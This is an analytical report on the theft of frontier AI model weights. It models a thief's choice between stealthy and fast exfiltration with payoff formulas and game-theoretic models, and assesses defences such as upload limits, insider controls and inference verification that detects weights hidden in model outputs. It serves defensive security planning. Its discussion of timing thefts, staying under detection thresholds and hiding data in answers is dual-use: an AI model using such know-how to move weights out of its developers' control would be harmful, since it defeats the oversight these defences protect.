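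Discovery of the theft can disrupt a thief's plans to exploit software flaws. As an invented example, suppose a thief finds ten usable flaws a month and each lasts two years on average before someone patches it. The supply eventually settles at 10 × 24 = 240. If discovery of the theft prompts a campaign that cuts the average life to six months, the supply settles at 60, a loss of three quarters. A thief who wants the model mainly to find such flaws therefore has a strong reason to keep the theft secret.

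The thief has less reason to hide the theft, but also a less valuable model, if defenders are already searching for flaws with a similar one. Suppose a programme like Glasswing has already cut the average life of a flaw to eight months. The thief then starts with only 80 usable flaws, and discovery of the theft removes only 20 of them.

Most thieves will probably plan several uses for the copy. Let *W* be the total value of a finished copy, *W*ₚ the part that comes from uses the victim can partly undo, and *q* the share of that part that discovery destroys. A thief who accepts discovery keeps *W* − *qW*ₚ, so secrecy protects at most *qW*ₚ of the copy's value, leaving aside punishment and any later thefts. *W*ₚ is small for a state that wants the model for its own laboratories and much larger for a spy agency that wants to break into foreign networks.

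The thief may also be able to hide its identity without hiding the theft. Lawsuits and sanctions require an identified thief, and Banerjee thinks states would avoid publishing a stolen model partly because being known as the thief would hurt them diplomatically. But the victim can still make patches or change the official model without knowing who took the weights.

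## When a thief should prefer speed to stealth

A thief may still want to stay hidden even if the copied weights keep all their value after discovery. Once the victim notices the theft, it can shut the thief out of its network, and the victim's government can retaliate. The thief has to weigh these risks against how much speed improves the chance of getting the weights.

### The payoff formula

Suppose the thief is choosing between two plans for stealing one model. A plan produces a finished copy with probability *p*, and the victim discovers the operation with probability *d*. The copy is worth *W*. A thief who escapes discovery keeps access to the network, which is worth *F* for later thefts. Discovery ends that access and also costs the thief *C*, which covers punishment, retaliation and the loss of tools that defenders now recognise. *C* is hard to estimate in practice, but here it is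 simply a given number. Multiplying each gain or loss by its probability gives the average worth of the plan:

*pW* + (1 − *d*)*F* − *dC*

Only *p* multiplies *W*, because the copy survives discovery. The loud plan is better than the quiet one when

*p*(loud)*W* + [1 − *d*(loud)]*F* − *d*(loud)*C* > *p*(quiet)*W* + [1 − *d*(quiet)]*F* − *d*(quiet)*C*

An *F* without a *d* in front of it appears on both sides and cancels. Collecting the *W* terms on the left and everything else on the right leaves

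[*p*(loud) − *p*(quiet)] · *W* > [*d*(loud) − *d*(quiet)] · (*F* + *C*)

The left side is the extra chance of getting the copy, multiplied by the copy's value. The right side is the extra chance of discovery, multiplied by the loss from discovery. *F* and *C* are added because discovery both ends the thief's access and brings the penalty. The right side is zero for a thief who has no use for further access and no fear of punishment, so that thief should choose whichever plan is more likely to succeed. If speed doesn't improve the chance of success, the left side is zero or negative, and the thief has no reason to choose speed over stealth, however valuable the model is.

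### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A quiet plan succeeds with probability 0.4, and the victim discovers it with probability 0.3. A loud plan succeeds with probability 0.7, and the victim is certain to discover it. The copy is worth 100, and a thief who is caught loses 10.

| Plan | *pW* | (1 − *d*)*F* | −*dC* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, *F* = 20 | 40 | 14 | −3 | 51 |
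| Loud, *F* = 20 | 70 | 0 | −10 | 60 |
| Quiet, *F* = 50 | 40 | 35 | −3 | 72 |
| Loud, *F* = 50 | 70 | 0 | −10 | 60 |

With these probabilities, the loud plan is better when 0.3*W* > 0.7(*F* + *C*), so the copy has to be worth more than about 2.33 times *F* + *C*. If the copy is worth 100, the loud plan is better when future access (*F*) is worth less than about 33, which includes a value of 20 but not 50.

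Better detection on its own can push a thief towards speed. Using the same numbers, suppose *F* is 50, so the thief prefers the quiet plan, and the victim then buys better monitoring that catches quiet operations 60 per cent of the time instead of 30. The quiet plan is now worth 40 + 20 − 6 = 54, so the thief switches to the loud plan, which is still worth 60. The monitoring has made theft less profitable, but it has also raised the chance that the thief gets the weights from 0.4 to 0.7. To avoid this, the victim must also make fast copying less likely to succeed, which depends partly on whether it can react before the copy is complete.

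The formula leaves out the value *L* that the thief loses if the victim discovers the theft and partly undoes some uses of the copy. Suppose that discovery is equally likely whether or not the copying succeeds. The loud plan then loses 0.7*L* and the quiet plan loses 0.4 × 0.3 × *L*, or 0.12*L*. With *F* = 20, the loud plan's lead of 9 disappears once *L* exceeds about 15.5. A spy agency that would lose only a sixth of the model's value on discovery should still prefer the quiet plan here.

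### The same choice when only access is at stake

Suppose that the thief cannot copy the model and can only use it through a hidden account, which yields 10 units of value a month until the victim notices. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent each month, the account lasts ten months on average and yields about 100 units. If the thief uses it so heavily that the victim notices within a week, it yields about 2.5. By contrast, a stolen copy worth 100 units keeps its full value however soon the victim notices, as long as the copying is finished by then.

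The loud plan has an advantage in the table only because the owner can't disable the stolen weights. If the owner could, the thief would keep the 100 only by succeeding and also escaping discovery. With *F* = 20, the quiet plan would then be worth 28 + 14 − 3 = 39. The loud plan would be worth −10, because the owner would always discover it and switch off whatever the thief took.

A thief who accepts certain discovery also has no reason to be only moderately noisy. While *d* is below 1, extra speed is worthwhile only if it adds more to *pW* than it adds to the terms in *F* and *C*. Once *d* reaches 1, further noise adds nothing to the right side of the inequality. The thief should then do whatever makes success most likely, unless the extra noise triggers the alarm early enough for the victim to stop the copying.

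### When to use up a way in

The formula compares two ways of carrying out a theft now, but a thief with a way into a network could also wait and use it later. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) studies this choice for anyone who holds a "resource", a method of exploiting a weakness in a particular target's computers. The holder knows the current stakes but only how likely various future stakes are. Using the resource may reveal it to the target, but if the holder waits, the target may happen to fix the weakness first.

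They define two probabilities over a period of, say, a year:

- **Stealth (*S*)** is the probability that the resource will still work next year if its holder uses it now.
- **Persistence (*P*)** is the probability that it will still work next year if its holder does not use it now.

Stealth in this sense depends on whether the intruder's access survives. An intruder might go unseen throughout a theft and still have low Stealth if the victim later notices that something is missing and fixes the weakness the intruder used.

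The holder picks a threshold *T* and uses the resource only in years when the stakes *s* are at least that high. Let *G*(*T*) be the average gain in such years, and let *w* be the value today of one unit next year, for which Axelrod and Iliev suggest 0.9. The value *V* of holding the resource is then

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) · [*G*(*T*) + *wSV*] + [1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)] · *wPV*

The first part covers years of use, when the holder collects the gain and keeps the resource with probability *S*. The second covers years of waiting, when there is no gain but the resource survives with probability *P*. Since *V* appears on both sides, one solves for it:

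*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) · *G*(*T*) / [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) · *w*(*P* − *S*)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die whose roll sets the stakes each year. Suppose Persistence (*P*) is 0.8 and Stealth (*S*) is 0.4. Using the resource on any roll gives a value of 5.47, while waiting for a six gives only 2.94, because the target will probably have fixed the weakness by then. The best policy is to use it on a three or higher, which gives 5.77. If *P* is only 0.1 and *S* is 0.05, the best policy is to use it on any roll. If the weakness is certain to last until someone uses it (*P* = 1) and *S* is 0.5, the best policy is to wait for a four or higher.

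The first equation also yields a simple rule. Using the resource today brings *s* + *wSV*, and waiting brings *wPV*, so the holder should use it when

*s* > *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

In the die example the right side is about 2.1, so a three is high enough and a two is not. This condition has the same form as the one for a loud theft. Both compare the gain from acting with the extra chance of losing the resource, multiplied by what the resource would have been worth later. That later value corresponds to *F*. There is no separate *C*, because Axelrod and Iliev count political damage as part of the gain or loss from each use.

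In the model, high enough stakes justify immediate use, however poor the Stealth. Until such stakes arise, low Stealth, high Persistence and a stakes distribution with rare but very large values all favour waiting. If the six faces of the die represent stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6, with *P* and *S* again at 0.8 and 0.4, the formula gives a best threshold of 8, so the holder skips three of the six faces instead of two.

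This model fits the theft of a copy well. The resource is the way into the network, and the gain is the finished copy, which the thief keeps even after losing the way in. A loud theft is a use with Stealth close to zero, so the thief should wait for an AI model valuable enough to justify losing the way in. A thief whose stakes hardly change from year to year has no reason to wait. Axelrod and Iliev give credit-card thieves and terrorists as examples, and a group that wants any sufficiently dangerous AI model might be another. Unlike rolls of the die, which are independent and show no trend, laboratories' models have tended to improve, so a thief can expect the stakes to be higher next year.

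How long a weakness lasts also matters. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that over three years other people rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in Chrome and Firefox, which suggests a Persistence close to 1. They also argue that when more people search for flaws, Persistence falls and those who hold flaws use them sooner. Project Glasswing and similar programmes have greatly increased the search for flaws since 2014. A thief who saves an unknown flaw for a future model now runs a greater risk of losing it unused, although slow patching of open-source software leaves some time to use a flaw after others find it.

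Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to four cases. The least stealthy was the attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which they attribute to Iran. It spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company quickly noticed and stopped it, and the clean-up took four days. In their account, Iran hurried because it wanted to show at home and abroad that it was not passive. Shortly before the attack, Stuxnet had been discovered, a computer worm that had damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and stayed hidden for 17 months.

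Axelrod and Iliev think that China should have waited for something more important before it stopped exporting rare-earth materials in September 2010. China controlled 97 per cent of the world's exports, and it stopped them during a dispute over a trawler captain whom Japan had detained. Japan released him within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so that China could not use the same threat again. A thief who gave up good access to a leading laboratory for an ordinary model would be making a similar mistake.

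These cases illustrate the model better than they test it, because nobody knows what probabilities the attackers had in mind, and Axelrod and Iliev infer them partly from what happened. For example, Chinese military hackers kept spying when the stakes were only moderate. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that the hackers may have expected their methods to become useless soon, or may have expected some targets not to notice. Either explanation would fit the model, so the case could hardly have counted against it.

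### Payoffs for time in control

A much-studied game called FlipIt starts from a different idea of what attackers want. In van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, an attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a computer, a password or an entire network. Either can seize it at any moment by paying for a move. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player learns who was in control only by moving. For an attacker a move might be a break-in, and for a defender it might be reinstalling a server or changing a password. Each player's score is

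share of time in control − cost per move × moves per unit of time

In the simplest version both players move at regular intervals, starting at a random moment. Suppose the defender moves every δ days and the attacker moves less often than that. Each break-in falls at a random point between two of the defender's moves, so it gives the attacker control for δ/2 days on average. If a break-in costs the attacker as much as *k* days of control are worth, the average profit from each one is

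δ/2 − *k*

If a break-in takes resources worth *k* days of control, a defender who resets everything more often than once every 2*k* days makes the attacker's net gain negative, and a sensible attacker gives up. For example, if *k* is 30, resetting every 50 days is enough. The defender gains from this only if its resets take few resources, so van Dijk and colleagues advise designers to build systems that can be reset often and with few resources.

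FlipIt describes access well. It fits both the attackers' hidden presence in SolarWinds' network and the signing key stolen from Microsoft, where the defender's move was to stop accepting the key.

It doesn't describe a finished copy of the weights. The defender's next move takes back the servers and leaves the thief with the file. Van Dijk and colleagues limit the game accordingly to an attacker who wants lasting control, "as opposed to achieving a one-time mission". Adding a copy to the calculation shows how much changes. Suppose that each break-in has a probability *p* of yielding a copy worth *W* days of control. The profit from the first break-in is then

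δ/2 + *pW* − *k*

With *k* = 30 and a reset every 20 days, the attacker earns 10 from control alone, for a net loss of 20. A 0.4 chance of a copy worth 100 adds an expected 40, turning the loss into an expected profit of 20. More frequent resets reduce the 10 but not the 40, unless they also interrupt the copying. After succeeding, the attacker gains nothing from copying the same model again and might as well stop. Van Dijk and colleagues want designers to assume that attackers will repeatedly compromise a system completely, including its secret keys. A company can tolerate this for keys because it can replace them, but one complete compromise is enough for an attacker to copy the weights.

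Later versions of FlipIt have mostly kept the original payoff. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders, but its basic game still rewards players for the time they spend in control and doesn't allow partial control of the resource. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024), which reviews FlipIt's successors, mentions a version in which the resource loses value exponentially with time. That could represent a model's ageing, but a player who lost control would still lose the whole resource.

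### A reward for the secret and a reward for control

*FlipLeakage* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2016) changes the payoff in a way that suits weights better. The attacker needs time to take over the resource and learns useful things along the way. The attacker receives a one-off reward *I* when the takeover is complete, then earns *B* per unit of time until the defender's next reset. The paper's example is a stolen cryptographic key, which immediately decrypts all the messages the attacker has already collected (*I*) and keeps decrypting new ones until the owner changes it (*B*). The reset stops the attacker from earning *B* but can't undo the leak that has already happened.

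Let δ be the time between resets, *t* the time the attacker needs for a complete takeover, *ℓ* the value of what leaks out before then, and *c* the cost of the attack. An attacker who finishes before the next reset earns, per unit of time,

[*ℓ* + *I* + *B*(δ − *t*) − *c*] / δ

If the reset comes first, the attacker gets only some of the leaked information and neither of the other rewards. Setting *I* to zero makes the game close to FlipIt, in which the attacker is rewarded only for keeping control. If *B* is zero instead, the attacker wants the copy and doesn't care about staying. Most real intruders would be between these two cases, since the network that holds the weights also holds other information worth reading.

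Farhang and Grossklags treat *t* as random, with an average of 1/λ, so the chance of finishing before the reset is 1 − e^(−λδ). If a complete takeover takes ten months on average, the attacker finishes before a monthly reset about 9.5 per cent of the time and before a yearly reset about 70 per cent of the time. Frequent resets therefore help protect the one-off reward, but they can't recover it once it is taken. They help less if a reset leaves the attacker with part of what the previous attempt gained, and the model allows that share to be anything from none to all.

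FlipLeakage needs changing before it fits weights. Its attacker collects *I* again after every successful return, which makes sense for keys because each new key opens a new batch of messages. A second copy of the same weights is worth nothing, so the attacker should collect *I* again only when the laboratory has a new model.

The other feature, which matters more for planning a defence, is that the attacker gains *I* but the defender doesn't lose it. The defender's score depends only on how much of the resource it controls and what its resets cost. In one numerical example, doubling the cost of a reset from 0.2 to 0.4 lengthens the best interval between resets from 0.87 to 1.47 units of time, and at a cost of 0.7 the defender does best to stop defending. It should also give up if attackers can take over very quickly. These conclusions apply to a defender who cares only about control. A company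 that would lose a model worth billions has a reason to keep defending that the game leaves out.

FlipIt and FlipLeakage help show what an attacker loses when the defender resets. In both games the attack goes unseen, so the attacker can't choose how detectable to be. Comparing conspicuous and stealthy plans requires probabilities of success and discovery that the attacker can trade against each other.

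### What the thief doesn't know

The thief has to estimate those probabilities, and a small error can reverse the decision. In the worked example with *F* = 20, the loud plan is better only if it succeeds more than 61 per cent of the time. A thief who believed the figure was 70 per cent would choose wrongly if it was 60. Even the experts RAND consulted disagreed about which defences would stop the strongest attackers. A thief who has spent months inside the network will know more than they did, but is unlikely to estimate the chance of success to within nine percentage points. The thief also cannot practise on the real target without risking discovery.

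The formula is more useful when the copy is worth far more than *F* and *C*. If its value rises from 100 to 1,000 while *F* and *C* stay at 20 and 10, speed needs to raise the chance of success by only 2.1 percentage points to justify certain discovery. The thief needn't know either probability well to see that. Farhang and Grossklags avoid the difficulty by assuming that both players know the important parameters, and Axelrod and Iliev leave it to future research. Axelrod and Iliev think the most work is needed on estimating the gains and losses from using a resource, including the political ones.

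Speed may also make success less likely. Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argues that cyber operations face a trade-off between speed, the intensity of their effects and the attacker's control over them, so improving one tends to worsen the other two. If a hurried theft is clumsier as well as louder, *p*(loud) may be lower than *p*(quiet), in which case the quiet plan is better at any value of *W*. Maschmeyer (2022) adds that such operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent, which is when a thief would be most tempted to hurry. His evidence comes from a case study of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. Healey (2022) disputes his conclusion that these trade-offs leave cyber operations with limited practical use, and thinks it ignores several key factors.

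The trade-off probably applies less strictly to copying than to sabotage. A saboteur has to make someone else's machines behave in a particular way, often for as long as the damage is supposed to continue, while someone copying a file needs those machines only until the copy is complete. Maschmeyer writes in Lawfare that an operation must stay hidden at least until it has produced its effect, which allows for this difference. But getting to the weights may well require the slow preparation he describes, even if the copying is quick. In that case, a plan that accepts detection from the first day could have a much lower *p* than one that accepts it only at the end.

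### Failure and second attempts

In the example, the loud plan fails 30 per cent of the time, leaving the thief with no copy, the loss of access worth 20 and a penalty of 10. If success and discovery are independent, the quiet plan ends that badly only 18 per cent of the time. The formula leaves out this difference because it uses only averages, but an official whose career depends on avoiding a public failure may take it into account.

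The quiet plan also has an advantage that the formula leaves out. In 42 per cent of cases it fails without anyone noticing, and the thief still has access. The formula assigns this outcome a value of *F*, or 20, but the thief could then make a loud attempt worth 60. That option adds 0.42 × 40 = 16.8 to the quiet plan and raises its value from 51 to 67.8. So even though the loud attempt beats a single quiet one, it is better to try quietly first and make the loud attempt only if the quiet one fails unnoticed.

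However, the model loses value while the thief makes the quiet attempt. If the copy would be worth less than about 73 by the time of the second attempt, the thief should be loud from the start. Speed is therefore better when a model loses a third of its value in a few months, and patience is better when it holds its value for years. This threshold applies only if the failed quiet attempt taught the victim nothing and left the thief's way in as good as before. Banerjee suggests that laboratories would tighten their security after a theft, so attackers might have only one chance, although he wouldn't be surprised if they had many.

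### Agencies that value secrecy for its own sake

A government agency may not maximise this formula. Intelligence services train people to avoid detection, and may reward them for it even when an operation no longer needs it. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website, this kind of habit slows US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's operations in computer networks. The command inherited a culture "built around patience, not speed" from the National Security Agency. As a result, operations that could help in a crisis within hours take weeks or months, a delay the article attributes to the organisation's design rather than the technology.

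One can represent such a preference by adding a value *H* for remaining unseen, which makes the right side of the inequality [*d*(loud) − *d*(quiet)] · (*F* + *C* + *H*). In the worked example with *F* = 20, an *H* of about 13 is enough to make the quiet plan better. An agency that valued secrecy at only a seventh of the model's worth would reject the loud theft, and outsiders might wrongly conclude that it was protecting future access or feared punishment.

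The evidence from Cyber Command concerns an American organisation, so it doesn't show how common such agencies are abroad, and American laboratories worry mainly about foreign ones. Axelrod and Iliev described Chinese military espionage as only moderately stealthy against vigilant targets, who frequently discovered it. The discoveries caused diplomatic trouble, and China denied responsibility, but the spying continued because many other targets had poor defences. Hackers who can tolerate frequent discovery presumably place little value on secrecy for its own sake.

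## Why the copy must be finished before the victim reacts

If the victim cuts the connection when a thief has copied only half of a model's files, the copy will produce nonsense, because text has to pass through every layer in turn and some layers are missing. Brown and colleagues therefore assume that part of a model is far less valuable than all of it. A thief who lacks only a small piece might be able to train a replacement, but still gets most of the model's value only at the end of the copying.

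Discovery is therefore harmless only once the copy is complete. A thief can afford to be noticed during the copying only if

copying time < time to notice + time to stop

The thief's preparations may set off an alarm before copying begins, which would leave less time to finish the copy than this suggests.

A thief who accepts detection gives up most of the time before the victim notices, since an alarm may go off within minutes. The thief still has the time the victim needs to stop the traffic. Someone has to believe the alarm, work out which machines to disconnect, and have the authority to disconnect them, which may cut off paying customers.

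### How long copying takes

In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the weights of a frontier model to take up 10 terabytes, or 80 trillion bits, by April 2027. Copying them would take about 2.2 hours at 10 gigabits a second, but roughly 90 days at 10 megabits a second, which is slower than many home connections.

Suppose the defender stops the copying at a constant rate of *r* per day, so that the average copy lasts 1/*r* days before someone stops it. A copy that takes *T* days then survives to the end with probability

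e^(−*rT*)

The rates in the table are invented. The victim would take an average of two days to stop a loud theft (*r* = 0.5) and 50 days to stop a quiet one (*r* = 0.02).

| Theft | Copying time | *r* | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud, 10 gigabits a second | 2.2 hours | 0.5 | about 95% |
| Quiet, 10 megabits a second | 90 days | 0.02 | about 17% |
| Loud, 10 megabits a second | 90 days | 0.5 | practically none |

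The thief in the first row can ignore the alarm because the copy will be finished before anyone is likely to act. In the last row, a thief who ignores the alarm has a chance of e^(−45), less than one in a billion billion, of finishing in time, so a thief who has only the slow connection must avoid detection.

A constant rate is a simplification. Real victims need some minimum time to react, which helps the fast copy, and the slow one leaves more evidence as it goes on. The rate for the quiet theft is also very uncertain. Dean used answers from a forecasting session in which ten participants put the chance at 46.9 per cent that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027. A constant rate of about 0.021 a day would produce that figure. This is close to the invented 0.02, but the participants were judging when the government would learn of a theft,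 not whether anyone would stop one in progress. Brown and colleagues assume a daily chance of detection of only 0.1 per cent, which they call highly situational, and they expect attackers to adjust their activity to keep it low. At that rate, a 90-day theft succeeds about 91 per cent of the time instead of 17 per cent.

Their model leaves out how much a busier thief raises the risk of detection, but the formula can be extended to include it. If the file has size *M* and the thief copies at speed *v*, the copying takes *M*/*v* days, and the chance of finishing is

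e^(−*r*(*v*) · *M*/*v*)

where *r*(*v*) is the rate at which the defender stops a copy made at that speed. Doubling the speed halves the time. If it also doubles *r*, the two effects cancel and the thief gains nothing by hurrying. Speed pays when *r* rises more slowly than *v*, and at the loud end it usually will, because once every alarm is ringing, extra speed can hardly make the victim react any sooner. In the table, the fast connection is a thousand times quicker than the slow one, but *r* is only 25 times higher. For the slow copy to be as safe as the fast one, its *r* would have to be 0.0005, which means going unstopped for more than five years on average.

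### Upload limits

The defender can control the connection speed with an upload limit, which caps how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored in a given time. The limit moves the loud thief from the first row of the table to the last, which removes the main reason for being loud, although it cannot revoke a copy that is already finished. In the payoff formula, it lowers *p*(loud) and leaves *W* unchanged. The thief then has to go back to stealth, and every method of finding intruders becomes useful again, because discovery during those 90 days ends the theft and leaves the thief with nothing.

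Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from 2024, describes an ambitious form of upload limit. Model weights are much larger than most company secrets, such as emails or source code. If all the answers a model ever gave its users amounted to less data than its weights, the company could cap total outgoing data below the size of the weights, and even a thief who controlled every server could never get the whole model out over the network. The post estimates that the answers of a laboratory's best model might total about as much data as its weights, or a few orders of magnitude more. It gives odds of about 25 per cent that such a limit could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about 60 per cent that limits would be a useful defence without guaranteeing that much. Its author is not a security expert and had spent about four hours writing the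 post, after some 30 to 50 hours of thinking and discussion.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* reported that the company had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures. Its systems can block traffic when unusual volumes suggest that someone is taking weights. The company expects the limits eventually to become so low that even an attacker who has otherwise broken deeply into its systems would find it very difficult to steal weights before being detected. At the time of the report, this was still an aim, and the company had designed the measures mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers.

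*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further, since the draft is meant to defeat the most capable states. It places the computers that handle the most sensitive weights in a separate enclosure within a network that has no outside connections. Hardware, not software, limits how fast data can leave the enclosure, so the cap should hold even if nobody notices the attempt. Each laboratory would set its limit according to the size of its model and the attackers it fears. The draft explicitly assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and a laboratory where this is untrue needs other controls.

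Whether a limit on outgoing traffic can slow the copying depends on how many people use the model. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that one chip running DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, produces at most about 10,000 tokens a second, and that each token takes two bytes to send. At that rate, 72 chips send about 12 megabits a second, close to the slow connection in the table. But a company that serves the public with 60,000 chips needs nearly 10 gigabits a second for the answers alone. A limit just above its normal traffic would still let 10 terabytes through in a little over two hours.

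The thief would have to displace almost every customer's answers to use all of that capacity, and customers would complain at once. A thief trying to stay hidden could not risk that, but one who accepts detection might tolerate two hours of complaints, so this company still has to be able to cut the connection quickly.

The company can also send less data out. Redwood Research's post suggests keeping a model's intermediate reasoning inside the data centre and compressing its answers using a weaker model whose theft would do little harm. The author hoped this might shrink the answers a hundredfold but called himself "radically uncertain". If it worked, 100 megabits a second would be enough for the company with 60,000 chips, and a thief who took over the entire connection would need nine days to copy the weights. Thiergart and colleagues likewise recommend removing reasoning and summarising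 results before anything leaves the enclosure. They mainly have in mind a laboratory that uses its best model internally to automate AI research. Upload limits suit this use much better than a popular chatbot, because few of the results need to leave the building.

Developers sometimes have to move the weights too, and any network limit strict enough to be useful would block them. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiments, which tested limits on traffic between machines rather than defences against theft, ordinary use of a model stayed below one megabyte a second, but loading the model exceeded the limit. The SL5 draft requires encrypted physical storage for such large transfers. The draft acknowledges that this could make it impractical to train one model across several distant data centres, and lists the problem among its open questions.

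### The two-month standard

Dean's forecast is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of a race between American and Chinese AI developers. It adapts RAND's five security levels to the theft of weights by adding a deadline. A company reaches a level if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping attackers of the corresponding class from stealing its frontier weights in under two months. A company could therefore meet the standard and still have its weights stolen in ten weeks. Dean thinks the main challenge in reaching the third level is restricting fast connections out of data centres.

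For April 2027, he lists a 10-terabyte model and a thief who needs to take 5 terabytes a month, or about 15 megabits a second. Some of his earlier figures don't fit the definition. For December 2025, for example, he lists a 4-terabyte model and a rate of 1 terabyte a month, so the theft would take four months.

In the scenario, China steals one model, and the leading American company responds by closing many of the fast connections out of its data centres, with fairly little harm to its research. The next model's weights fill about 10 terabytes, and a similar theft would now take more than three months. That implies an average speed of no more than about 10 megabits a second, as in the slow rows of the table. The scenario doesn't claim that slower connections alone would defeat a top-priority operation by a leading state. It also relies on inspections of the data centres and on American spies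 noticing the preparations.

Someone who commented on the scenario before its release later became less optimistic about upload limits, after developers moved towards smaller models that get more of their ability from later rounds of training and stronger compression came to seem possible. The commenter guessed that China would probably have stolen the full weights a second time, although a single theft remained plausible.

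Copying time is proportional to file size, so halving a model's file halves the time and raises the chance of finishing to the square root of what it was. The quiet theft in the table would then succeed about 41 per cent of the time instead of 17. Dean expects frontier models to shrink to 5 terabytes by December 2027, as automated research makes them more efficient. At 10 megabits a second, a file that size takes 46 days to copy, so a limit that met the two-month standard in April would fail it in December unless the company lowered the limit.

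Brown and colleagues found in 2026 that compressing weights can shorten some thefts from months to days. The defender therefore has to base the limit on the smallest version a thief would still find useful, not on the size of the files on its own servers. Nobody can be sure how small that version is, and further research can only reduce it.

An upload limit offers almost no protection for algorithmic secrets. Dean's standard for protecting them concerns the loss of a single kilobyte, which a 10-megabit-per-second connection can send in less than a thousandth of a second. He says stealing weights requires a data rate about a million times higher than stealing secrets, but his own figures of 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes a month differ by a factor of two billion.

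### Theft by hand

Network limits don't apply to an insider who carries a storage device out of the building. Walking out with 10 terabytes in half an hour moves the data more than four times as fast as the 10-gigabit connection would. The victim can stop this theft only before the insider gets away, however quickly it reacts afterwards.

Much of the research on network theft leaves out the insider who carries the weights out on a drive. Brown and colleagues assume the attacker is not a physical insider. Redwood Research's post describes a thumb drive as the remaining way out once upload limits work. The post proposes a data centre with a single entrance, where guards search and scan everyone who leaves and staff work in groups of five who watch one another. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to be present in the most sensitive areas and two to authorise critical operations on the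 weights. They also question whether private companies can vet their employees well enough without government help. Their rule for large transfers deliberately puts weights on portable storage, so its safety depends on the encryption and on who holds the keys.

Upload limits may therefore lead some thieves to recruit employees rather than hack more quietly. These thieves may also accept discovery, since the employer may learn of the theft the next morning. But an employee is easier to identify and arrest than a foreign hacker, so the person who carries the device has much more to lose from being caught than the government that receives it.

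### Being caught or going slowly

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, distinguish three speeds of theft over a network:

- **Fast:** the weights are gone before any person can intervene.
- **Intermediate:** the theft takes days or weeks, so the victim's security staff may detect and stop it.
- **Slow:** the theft takes months or years, and the model may no longer be valuable when the thief has all of it.

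One paper on detecting weight theft argues that any detection scheme forces the attacker to choose between being caught, with the consequences that follow, and staying below the level the scheme can detect. The paper's own scheme targets a thief who controls the servers running a model and hides pieces of its weights in the answers sent to customers. An isolated computer reruns a random sample of past answers with the same model and the same random numbers. Honest answers should be almost identical when rerun, with only small differences caused by hardware, so hidden data shows up as a larger deviation.

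In tests on publicly available models, checking answers this way left less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the largest model's answers available for hiding data. That model has 30 billion parameters, or weights. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one if the service sends out about a terabyte of data each day. The calculation assumes that the thief has no other way of getting data out, cannot tamper with the checking computer and cannot predict which answers it will check.

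The 200 days apply only to a thief who wants to avoid being flagged. One who doesn't care can still use the whole connection and finish in a day, so the scheme protects the weights only if the victim cuts the connection within that day. For the fast thefts in the list, the cut-off has to be automatic because people would react too late. A hardware limit works without any reaction, but it has to leave room for legitimate traffic. The two defences work best together because the limit gives the victim time to respond to a thief who doesn't mind being flagged, and the checks slow down one who stays within the limit to avoid it.

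## How fast a stolen model loses its value

A stolen model keeps working as well as ever, but its advantage, the difference between what the thief can do with it and without it, shrinks over time. The advantage is gone once the thief can build, buy or download an equal model. A theft slow enough to stay under an upload limit takes months, and by the end the thief may be able to download a model just as good.

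Few thieves can build a frontier model, but many can buy access to one. Developers sell access to most frontier models, and the distillers described earlier got thousands of accounts even though the owners had banned them. A stolen copy of a model already sold this way is no more capable than the version available through an account, but the owner can't monitor the thief's use or cut it off. Open-weight models give the same freedom, because anyone can download the weights and nobody can then monitor or disable the copies. For most thieves, therefore, a stolen model loses its value as fast as open-weight models catch up with it.

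### How far open models trail

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. An earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025 found an average lag of three months. Epoch AI measured the 2026 lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

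The test favours open models. Epoch redraws the benchmark results at random many times, recalculates the scores, and counts an open model as level if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the redraws. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

Epoch's count starts on the last day the older model held the record, but a thief's advantage starts when the copy is ready, which can be much earlier. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It held the highest score in Epoch's table, 150 points, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it on 18 November. The open model Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5's score on 20 April 2026, five months after GPT-5 lost the record. Someone who stole GPT-5 on its release day would have stayed ahead of the open models for more than eight months, and someone who stole it before release would have stayed ahead for longer.

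The thief's advantage therefore also includes the time a model holds the record. Between August 2025 and April 2026, six models held the record in succession, for about six weeks each on average. Adding six weeks to a lag of four to six months gives a thief who takes the best model on its release day an advantage of roughly five and a half to seven and a half months. Losing the record to another closed model matters little to this thief, who can't download that one either.

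The newest general figures are similar. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that frontier models had already reached. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

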